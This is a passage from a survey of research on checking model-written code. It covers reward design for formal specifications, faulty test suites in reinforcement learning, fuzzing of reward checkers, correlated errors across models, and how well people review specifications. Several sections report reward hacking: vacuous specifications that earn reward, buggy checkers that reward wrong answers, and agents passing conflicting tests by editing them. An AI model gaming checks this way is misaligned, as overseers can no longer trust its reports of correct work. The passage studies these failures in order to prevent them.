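Under these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore gave zero reward to vacuous specifications, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, and to any output that changed the program or added unproved assumptions.

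A graded reward can favor the stronger of two specifications that would both pass a yes-or-no comparison with the reference. One method in the SpecRL study searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. The reference specification says only that if `found` is true, the list contains a match. It rejects just 2 of the 8 wrong outputs because it allows the method to miss an item that is there. A model trained with a bonus like the one in *Re:Form* added that `found` must be true if the first item matches. This specification earned the full bonus because it was stronger than the reference, but it rejected only 5 of the 8 wrong outputs. The SpecRL model wrote that `found` is true if and only if the list contains a match, which rejected all 8.

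To see what each part of the reward contributed, Huang and colleagues removed some parts, retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and tested it on programs made of several connected methods. With the full reward, 4.4% of its attempts verified, and its specifications rejected 22.2% of the wrong outputs. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the specifications rejected only 19.1%. Fewer attempts also verified, probably because a method with a weak contract gives Dafny too little information to verify the methods that call it. Without the reward for verifying, the specifications rejected 29.4% of the wrong outputs, but fewer attempts verified than the 1.7% that did before reinforcement learning.

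None of the variants removed the rule that gives vacuous specifications zero reward, so its contribution is unknown. Absolute scores were also low, with even the 7-billion-parameter model passing verification in only 10.4% of attempts, close to GPT-5.1's 11.1%.

A more basic limit is that SpecRL treats the program's own output as correct. Training on faulty programs in this way would therefore reward contracts that accept the faulty behavior, like those Wang and colleagues found.

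### Tests that reward wrong code or punish right code

Most reinforcement learning for code uses tests instead of proofs, and models now generate many of those tests. A false positive is an incorrect program that passes because the tests are too weak. A false negative is a correct program that fails because a test expects the wrong result or uses an input the task doesn't allow.

False negatives become a serious problem in large test suites if a program must pass every test to receive any reward. If each test had a 1-in-200 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 63% of suites with 200 tests would contain at least one wrong test. On those tasks, a correct program would usually receive no reward, while a program with the same error as the test could receive the full reward.

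Checking tests against solutions known to be correct can remove many bad ones. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, needed large new tests to train models to write faster programs. They began with 12,275 contest problems and re-ran people's submitted solutions to confirm which were correct. For each problem, a model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each program. They kept a test only if the human solutions all gave the same output.

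Two tasks described earlier show how such a filter works. For the function that removes repeated numbers, correct programs agree on the output for [1,2,3,2,4], so the filter would keep this test, which would reject a program that keeps the first copy. In the contest problem about rectangles, a generated input might break the guarantee that a suitable point exists. Correct programs rely on that guarantee, so they could return different points or crash, and their disagreement would show that the test is bad.

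A disagreement can have other causes, however. Chambon and colleagues point out that a new failure may mean that the test is invalid, the solution is mislabelled, or the problem is unsuitable. They removed tests, solutions and entire problems, leaving 2,723 of the 12,275 problems. Agreement doesn't prove that a test is valid either, because correct programs may happen to give the same output for a forbidden input. And if a problem has several right answers, a simple comparison of outputs would discard valid tests.

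Training with the additional correctness tests didn't clearly make models better at programming. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a separate collection, when trained with the original tests and 55.3% when trained with the additional ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both false positives and false negatives. To reduce false positives, they collected faulty programs that pass some of the existing tests and asked a model for new tests that make at least one of them fail. To reduce false negatives, they used a generated program to check that each input obeys the problem's constraints, and a reference solution to recalculate the expected output. They then grouped tests that catch the same faulty programs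 and chose a varied set of about 200 tests per problem.

They assumed that some bad tests would remain, so they changed the reward as well. A program earns 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction of tests it passes. A correct program that fails one bad test out of 200 therefore earns just under 0.1. That can still be the best score in the group if no other attempt passes every test, and GRPO then magnifies the program's small lead by dividing by the standard deviation. But if another attempt passes every test, including the bad one, the correct program will usually have a negative advantage.

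Qwen3-32B scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench after training with these tests and this reward, compared with 65.4% after training with an existing set of generated tests. Most of this modest three-point gain came from the tests, since the model scored 67.8% without the graded reward. Chambon and colleagues estimate that, with about 300 problems, the choice of problems alone can shift a score by about four points in either direction, although comparing methods on the same problems reduces that uncertainty.

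### Looking for faults before training

A team can also test the checker itself before training begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. For three kinds of answer, Ray wrote small checkers with typical bugs, along with stricter versions, and ran both on answers already known to be right or wrong.

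The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong answers to mathematics problems, 87% of the wrong requests to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none. These rates don't measure how often real checkers fail, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the answers to exploit them. But the experiment shows that fuzzing can locate a known kind of bug and indicate which repair matters. In one series of repairs, the code checker at first accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring programs to return a value, rather than just print text, cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0.

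Ray also ran an existing tool, math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 contained the right number but didn't state it in the required final form. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the trainer wants. A stricter tool accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, compared with 90 for math-verify.

In a small simulation of training, a search procedure chose among answer templates according to the reward. With the buggy mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of answers were right by the strict standard. With the strict checker, the average reward equalled the share of correct answers. The simulation isolates how repeated rewards amplify a checker's mistakes, but it had no language model, and its fixed pool of templates made the exploits easy to find.

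Fuzzing needs labelled answers. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) looked for a different fault without using labels. They looked for tests that contradict the task description. No correct program can pass these tests. A coding agent can therefore succeed only by cheating, for example by editing the tests, so rewarding success would reward cheating.

SpecGuard uses three agents. One writes an executable Lean specification from the description and the codebase without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into Lean. The third connects the two, and Lean then tries to prove that the specification fails at least one test. Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated it on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, after altering the tests to conflict with the descriptions. They compared it with a model judge that could inspect the code and tests and took a majority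 vote of five judgments. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Verdict | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found in an altered task | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict found and certified by Lean | 51.1% | none |
| Altered task declared free of conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered task left undecided | 34.9% | none |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than the judge, but its miss rate was nearly five times lower because it left many cases undecided that the judge declared sound. A team that also held back the undecided tasks would stop about 92% of the altered tasks, but would withhold about 24% of the good ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts.

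Lean's certificate proves only that the two translations conflict. In a manual audit of 60 certified cases, 52 formalizations were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from GitHub projects. SpecGuard found 9 of them, 8 with certificates, classified 1 as free of conflict and left 12 undecided.

This method can't find a check that is merely too weak. The cowbell contract doesn't contradict its task, since every correct program returns a number of at least 0. Tan's model learned to write the same program that Silva and colleagues used to expose the ladder method's contract. Trying a few constant answers on every task before training would be much less work and would catch contracts like these. It wouldn't catch the problem in the farm task, where the postcondition rejects wrong constants but the helper still reveals the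 answer.

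## Whether a second model provides an independent check

In many of the setups described above, a model checks its own work or another model's by writing tests, judging a specification or reviewing code. The value of such a check depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

### How a misreading gets past the check

Suppose again that a user wants every repeated number removed from a list, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4]. A misunderstanding could survive as follows:

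1. The model misreads the request and writes a program that keeps one copy of each number.
2. The check comes from the same reading, so the test expects [1,2,3,4].
3. The program and the test agree, and the test passes.
4. The user takes the pass as evidence that the program is right.

Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that an agent writing both a program and its tests derives both from its interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the program and tests can agree with each other while both conflict with the specification. Having a separate agent write the tests helps only if it avoids the same misinterpretation, which it could pick up by reading the code, for instance.

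The weakest premise is that the check comes from the same reading. A model that reads the request again may read it differently, even if it is the same model. Suppose the code misreads 10% of requests, and let *c* be the probability that the check repeats a misreading that the code has made. The share of all requests that end in an undetected error is then

0.1 × *c*

If the code misreads 10% of requests, and the checker shares the misreading in a fraction *c* of those cases, the share of requests with an undetected error is 10% times *c*. This is 1% if *c* is 0.1, 5% if *c* is 0.5, and 10% if *c* is 1, which is no better than having no check. If the checker also misreads 10% of requests, but independently of the code, *c* is at most 0.1. It is lower if a request can be misread in several ways, because a checker with a different misreading will usually disagree with the code and raise an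 alarm. An independent checker would therefore cut undetected errors at least tenfold.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this question with human programmers long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

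The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Authors can therefore make the same error without misreading the request, because part of the problem is hard. The experiment covered only one problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

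Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle may contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies. The choice of agent still mattered, because none of the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed.

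A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although a single bad program accounted for over half of the 387. When two of the three programs had the same fault, the wrong answer won the vote.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from the same model with programs from different ones, using 12 models and 224 contest problems. It calculated how much three-way voting would improve reliability if failures were independent. Actual voting achieved 27% of that improvement when the programs came from one model and 44% when they came from at least two. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures are therefore less correlated across different models, but still far from independent. No combination was more reliable than the strongest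 model alone.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail the same test in different ways, so shared mistakes are easier to identify in answers to multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

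Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which the 33% baseline ignores. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, since models that give the same correct answer would then both be marked wrong. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an estimate of *c*. If the second model erred on half of the questions that the first one got wrong, *c* would be about 0.3.

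Shared errors also limit the benefit of asking more models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was below the best single model's 90.5%.

Zietsman (2026) argues that such errors make it circular for a model to review code without an outside specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Using another company's model makes shared errors less likely, but the reviewer still has no specification to check the code against.

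In a small experiment by Zietsman, four models each reviewed five functions with planted bugs, five times per function, without being given the relevant rules. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini detected the error in every review, but Claude and Codex never did, and Claude's output gave the swapped values as the official ones. Another function broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and no model detected this in any of the 20 reviews. A second model therefore helped only if it could recall the rule without being given it.

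Zietsman proposes writing executable specifications first and requiring code to pass them. Such tests caught all five bugs, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Zietsman also accepts that if the specification is wrong, a wrong program will pass. If a model writes the specification from its own reading of the request, the specification is no more independent than any other check the model writes.

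### Each model's tests on every model's repairs

If models are especially blind to their own errors, their tests should catch fewer of their own mistakes than of other models'. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Accepted but Wrong*, using 73 tasks built around upgrades to Python, Node.js or SQLite. In 66 tasks the upgrade broke a program or changed its results, and the other seven were controls in which the old program still worked. After one upgrade, a program printed `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`. Models had to restore the required behaviour by choosing among prepared code fragments.

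Four models also wrote test inputs, based on the release notes and a description of what the program must do. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version. For the 21 tasks on which all four models had written usable inputs, this table gives the share of wrong repairs that passed:

| Writer of the test inputs | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | qwen3.6-35b's repairs |
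|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40.0% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 23.4% |

On average, 16.1% of wrong repairs passed when the model that wrote the repair also wrote the test inputs, and 18.7% passed when a different model wrote them. This gives no sign that models' tests are especially likely to miss their own errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test writer's ability matters more than its independence, since GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the four models, wrote the best tests overall.

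However, the averages combine opposite patterns. For gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b, the model's own inputs caught fewer of its wrong repairs than any other model's inputs did. For the other two models, their own inputs caught the most. Excluding GPT-5.6-luna reverses the overall comparison, with 21.5% of wrong repairs passing in same-model pairs and 15.6% in mixed pairs.

Chance could also explain much of this. Another set of inputs that GPT-5.6-luna had written with the same prompt caught all of gpt-oss-20b's wrong repairs, while the set in the table missed 12.5%. Chen and colleagues made the comparison after seeing their main results, report no confidence intervals for it, and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

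The design also leaves out the main danger in the four-step argument. The old program supplied the expected outputs, so a model's misreading could affect which inputs it chose but could not make an expected output wrong.

A later part of the study allowed that error. Three of the models wrote whole programs, along with up to five tests that included their own expected outputs. They made four attempts at each of 52 tasks. These are the results for programs that ran without errors on a typical input:

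| | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3.6-35b | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 137 | 174 | 199 |
| Wrong programs | 43 | 65 | 23 |
| Wrong programs that passed a typical-input check and the model's own tests | 9 (21%) | 10 (15%) | 15 (65%) |
| Right programs that failed the model's own tests | 61 of 94 (65%) | 53 of 109 (49%) | 23 of 176 (13%) |

The percentages for wrong programs that passed are rough estimates of *c*. GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs but had the highest *c*, so undetected errors made up 7.5% of its programs, compared with 6.6% and 5.7% for the weaker models. The weaker models' tests also rejected about half or more of the correct programs, so their low values don't mean the tests were good.

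These estimates of *c* include tests that were too weak to expose an error, as well as tests that repeated a misreading. Each model wrote the program and the tests in a single response, which probably made the two more likely to share a reading. GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs came from only nine of the upgrade changes, so its 65% estimate is especially uncertain.

### A new session compared with a different model

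Sion and April tested whether a new session with the same model is enough for an independent check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from detailed specifications, along with its own tests. Then a verifier, either Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a new session or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after seeing the program. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults and repeated the whole process five times.

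| Writer of the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| Claude, in the session that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Claude, in a new session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, in a new session | 85.1% |

Sion and April preregistered both comparisons involving the new Claude session, and both differences were statistically significant. Two of the faults tied data to a login session instead of to the user. Claude had programmed this correctly, but its original tests never covered it. The new Claude session caught these faults in 6 of 10 opportunities.

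This result supports separate testing, but it provides no evidence about shared misreadings, because Claude's programs were correct in all 15 runs. The original tests were incomplete but not wrong. The new session also did more work, since it wrote tests in two phases and received examples of mutants its tests had missed. GPT-5.5 used only about half as many tokens as the new Claude session. With only one model from each company, the experiment can't separate the effect of the provider from that of the model's ability.

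The extra tests led to false rejections. After the researchers corrected a fault in their test runner, the new Claude session's tests still rejected a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs, while GPT-5.5's tests did so in none.

### Hiding the code, changing the model or using a stronger writer

Of these three remedies, hiding the code from the test writer has the most direct evidence. Konstantinou and colleagues found that the same models caught more faults when they wrote tests without seeing the faulty code. The benefit is specific to faulty code, though. When Sion and April used correct code, Claude's tests caught 93.7% of the planted faults if Claude saw the program from the start and 90.6% if it never saw it. Since nobody knows beforehand whether the code is correct, it seems sensible to write one set of tests before looking at the code, and more can follow afterwards.

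The evidence for using a different model as the checker is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models made joint failures less common, but GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than a new session of Claude did, and the comparison by Chen and colleagues was inconclusive. A different model can also be a poor checker. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, models reviewing finished code were right only 53% of the time. Adding a second model of similar ability makes more sense than replacing a strong checker with a weaker one for the sake of independence.

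Fairly good evidence supports using a stronger model to write test inputs when the model that writes the code is weak. Chen and colleagues tested this on a larger collection of wrong repairs, 33.7% of which passed when tested on typical inputs alone. Adding up to three inputs from Qwen3-8B reduced this to 18.2%, compared with 9.4% for qwen3.6-35b and 5.8% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna used a different prompt from the other two, so its better result may not be due entirely to ability.

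This remedy is unavailable when the strongest available model writes the code. The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. For each task, the researchers had written one input aimed at the documented change. Among wrong whole programs that had passed the model's own tests, these inputs exposed 8 of 9 from gpt-oss-20b and 5 of 10 from qwen3.6-35b, but only 4 of 15 from GPT-5.6-luna.

None of the three remedies adds information about what the user wanted, but a checker can detect when that information is missing. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. When Claude started from the specification alone in a new session, it raised two of them in most runs, including whether an empty payment-retry key is valid. It raised none when it was given the program from the start, perhaps because the code had already settled each point. GPT-5.5, also starting from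 the specification alone, raised none.

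## Whether people can check the specifications models write

A model can notice that a request leaves something open, but only the user can decide what was intended. If only the user can confirm that a specification is right, having a model write it helps only to the extent that people can review a specification accurately and more easily than they could write one.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri proposes giving people small pieces to review. A tool can show the user a single test or short property that addresses a likely ambiguity in the request. For larger programs, Lahiri suggests class invariants. A class groups data with the functions that work on them, and its invariant is a condition that every one of those functions must preserve, such as "this list is always sorted". Lahiri expects one well-chosen invariant to replace hundreds of specifications for single functions and so make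 review manageable, but gives no measurements of people reviewing them. An invariant also doesn't cover everything a function should do. A function that discarded every new item would keep the list sorted, so someone who had approved only the invariant would not be protected against that error.

### Approving one test at a time

Lahiri's main evidence about users comes from TiCoder, a tool described by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests from the user's description. TiCoder runs every test on every program and scores each test by how evenly it divides them:

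score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it splits the programs into those that pass and those that fail. A test that every program passes scores 0, because the user's answer wouldn't help to choose between them. If ten programs split five and five, the score is 1, and an answer of "pass" or "fail" removes half of them. The user sees the highest-scoring test and answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the input isn't allowed. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and can then show another test.

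Fifteen people tried this on three short Python tasks. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. The tasks were to recognise two lowercase words joined by an underscore, find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and find the largest product of an increasing run of numbers. Each task came with five programs, four of them wrong, and participants had to say which one, if any, was right. Each person used a different assistant for each task. One listed only the programs, and the other two began with questions about two tests.

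| | No questions | Approve or reject each test | Supply each test's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

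The size of the gain is uncertain because each percentage is based on only about 15 attempts. Part of the gain was automatic, because correct answers about the tests removed one or two wrong programs before the participant had to read any code. Fakhoury and colleagues also chose tasks for which the model could write tests that exposed its own typical mistakes. The study is decent evidence for the workflow as a whole, but weaker evidence that people judge tests well.

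One of the tests gave the list [1,2,4,6] and expected 0, which is right because the task counts from 0. Everyone who saw the test in this form approved it. When the assistant hid the 0 and asked for the result, half the participants answered 0 and half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some people might well have approved the test if the model had written 3 instead. A test in another task made a more obvious mistake, treating "Hello_world" as two lowercase words, and everyone asked to approve or reject it rejected it. In TiCoder, wrong answers from users can eliminate every correct program.

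In the paper's larger experiment, a reference program answered the questions in place of human users, and its answers were always correct. On MBPP, a collection of short exercises, GPT-4-32k's top suggestion was right for 67% of problems before any questions, 82% after one approve-or-reject question and 84% after five. Fakhoury and colleagues regard these gains as an upper bound on what real users would get.

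### How well people read formulas

A few tests are not enough for a proof, so someone has to read the formal conditions directly. Several experiments on whether people can do this used temporal logic, a family of languages for saying what must happen over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), for example, has operators for "always", "eventually", "in the next step" and "until".

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, compared reading with writing. They asked people who already knew some LTL to put short formulas into English and to write formulas for English sentences:

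| Group | Errors when reading | Errors when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in the same course, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

In every group, people made about half as many errors when reading, which supports Lahiri's case. Experience reduced errors in both tasks but didn't eliminate them in either. One common misreading was to think that "x until y" allows y never to happen, when LTL requires y to happen eventually. About half of the 2021 students, 9 of the 11 later ones and two of the researchers misread at least one formula this way.

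Besides putting a formula into English, a reviewer must decide whether it rules out everything it should. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL. Their 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it.

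Participants were right 45% of the time on average, where random guessing among three answers would give 33%. They were usually right when the specification guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when it was too weak and allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Participants preferred an English version of the formulas to the raw symbols, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong, although greater familiarity was associated with somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.28).

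Capture the flag is an unusual task and few programmers know temporal logic, so the most relevant experiment for generated specifications is one that used ordinary Python. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, Brun and Endres, 2026) describes this experiment with 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. It used 26 HumanEval functions and postconditions that GPT models had written for the earlier study by Endres and colleagues. Participants saw a function that they could assume was correct, its description and one postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected some correct result, so all the incorrect ones were too strong, though they may also have had other faults.

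The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took longer on average to catch an incorrect postcondition (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds).

These rates would make review a weak filter. If 20 of 100 generated postconditions were incorrect, reviewers would approve about 10 of them, along with about 59 of the 80 correct ones. About 15% of the approved postconditions would be incorrect, compared with 20% before review, and the reviewers would have rejected about 21 correct ones.

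Kaufman and Murali predicted in advance that explanations in plain English would help, but they found no overall benefit. People were 54% accurate when a comment left out part of what the postcondition required, compared with 63% when there was no comment, yet the incomplete comments made them more confident. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. People tended to rate a correct postcondition as more complete if it caught more faulty programs, but the correlation was only 0.18.

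The postconditions came from old models, but that matters less in a study of human readers. If anything, newer models may make subtler mistakes. The participants received a $12 gift card, and people might review more carefully when a mistake would harm their own project.

Because people's confidence did not predict their accuracy, asking them whether a specification looks right is a poor way to measure its quality. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, 17 graduate students rated how well specifications for C functions captured the program's purpose. The ratings were favourable, but nobody tested whether the students would have noticed a fault.

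Slow review by a specialist does find errors. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author with Lean experience read 300 Lean specification problems without help from a model and found confirmed errors in 21. An attempted proof exposed one more. But where the specification itself was at fault, human review and proof attempts mostly caught different errors, overlapping on only 3 of 14, which suggests that some errors escaped both. The disagreements among reviewers of Lean translations are another reason not to rely on a single reader.

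### An input that exposes a wrong formula

In the Python experiment, the gap between people's accuracy on the correct and the incorrect postcondition was widest for a function called `common`. It takes two lists and returns the numbers they share, sorted, with each number listed once. This is the incorrect postcondition, in which `l1` and `l2` are the input lists and `ret` is the result:

```python
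assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function accepted it. The code goes through `l1` item by item, so a shared number that occurs twice in `l1` also occurs twice in the list that `ret` must equal. The phrase `ret.count(value) == 1` nevertheless looks like the requirement that each number appear once.

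The function's description includes two examples, and neither exposes the mistake. One of them does have a repeated number, but in the second list, where repetition makes no difference. A repeated number in the first list settles the matter:

| Input lists | If each shared number appears once | If repeats in the first list stay | Results the postcondition accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] | [2,3] | [2,3] | [2,3], [2], [3] and [] |
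| [1,1,2] and [1,4] | [1] | [1,1] | only [] |

In the top row, the two readings of "shared numbers" give the same answer, and the postcondition accepts it. In the bottom row, they give different answers, and the postcondition rejects both. A user who couldn't follow the formula could still say whether [1,1,2] and [1,4] should give [1] or [1,1]. Lahiri illustrates TiCoder with nearly the same question, in which the request is to find the shared elements of two lists and the user decides whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, TiCoder drops the programs that keep repeats.

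People seldom look for such an input unprompted. Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud while judging postconditions. The programmers decided that a postcondition was wrong in 29 cases. In 18 of these, they worked through an example that it failed, but in 14 of the 18 they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. A tool that picks the input saves people from having to look for one.

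The postcondition also accepts the empty list for every input. A user asked only about correct results would never discover this. Lahiri describes a similar contract in Dafny, also for a function that returns the common elements of two lists. It required every number in the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but an automated check then showed that an empty result always satisfies it. To expose this flaw, a tool would have to ask the user about a wrong result, such as whether [1,2] and [2,3] may give an empty list.

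The same approach works for temporal logic, where a sequence of events takes the place of the input. For *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) collected 36 difficult sentences from five experts, along with the formula each expert had in mind. One sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b must hold at the same step as a or at the next one, but the tool's formula required b exactly two steps after a. If a holds only at step 1 and b only at step 2, the expert's formula allows the sequence and the tool's forbids it. Asking the expert whether this sequence should be allowed would have revealed the misunderstanding.

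The nl2spec tool shows which phrase of a sentence became which piece of the formula, and lets the user correct individual pieces. It translated 16 of the 36 sentences correctly at first and 31 after such corrections. Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and knew the intended formulas, so although most of the errors were easy to repair, an ordinary user might not have spotted them.

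*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates the search for revealing sequences. Its program keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far, then looks for a sequence on which two of them disagree. For example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another, but one candidate formula requires only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup. The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies that candidate but breaks the intended rule, so the user rejects the sequence. When it compared all the remaining candidates, the program identified all 36 formulas in the tests, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. Here too the user was simulated, and its verdicts were always right. One wrong verdict would permanently remove the intended formula from the candidates.

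Questions of this kind can only distinguish between interpretations that the tool already includes. If every program a model writes shares the same misreading, no test will separate the programs on that point, so nothing will prompt a question about it in TiCoder. The user might still notice the misreading in a test shown for another reason.

### When nobody has decided what the program should do

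*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that applies formal methods to clients' software, questions whether users have an intention for the specification to match. It describes clients who, when asked whether a system should allow some behaviour, said they had never thought about it. The essay also repeats a saying in the field that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. On this view, generating a specification skips useful work, because the model picks an answer to each open question and the user may never learn that the question existed.

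None of the experiments above measured this loss, and the nearest evidence concerns code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 participants rated how well they understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with a model. Eighteen rated both the same, 12 rated their own code higher and 3 rated the model's higher. These ratings are self-assessments, which the studies of confidence give good reason to distrust, and they don't show whether anyone's idea of the requirements changed.

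The essay goes further and argues that for most software no precise, coherent specification could be written, because designers and users have never agreed on one. It names compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) as exceptions, and notes that these are also where formal verification has succeeded. Its main example of software without an agreed specification is PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many independent implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair documents that break the standard, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection of PDF files, most were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but the result matched neither what existing readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

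If that is right, there is no standard for judging a complete specification that a model writes for such a system, so even a careful reviewer can't say whether it is correct. Making proofs easier wouldn't help either. The essay predicts that people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

Galois still recommends partial specifications, such as test cases, which are immediately useful and take a development team little effort. Lahiri's proposal doesn't require a complete specification either. A user can reject [1,1] as the common elements of two lists without deciding the right output for every other input. Developers of a PDF reader could likewise agree on what to do with one damaged file, even if nobody can define a valid PDF. If the user has no preference, TiCoder accepts "undefined" as an answer, and a tool could record that case as open.

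Looking at concrete cases can also lead people to some of the discoveries they would miss by having a model generate the specification. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous driving situations in signal temporal logic, describes a tool that displays an example of behaviour satisfying a formula. The paper reports that the tool helped its authors, who had backgrounds in logic, find gaps between what they had written and what they meant. In the TiCoder study, participants who were unsure what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant struggled to phrase a question until they had a test case to refer to. When a consultant or a program asks about a situation the client has never considered, the client has to think about it. But the answer covers only that situation, and a proof would still need a rule for all the cases nobody asked about.
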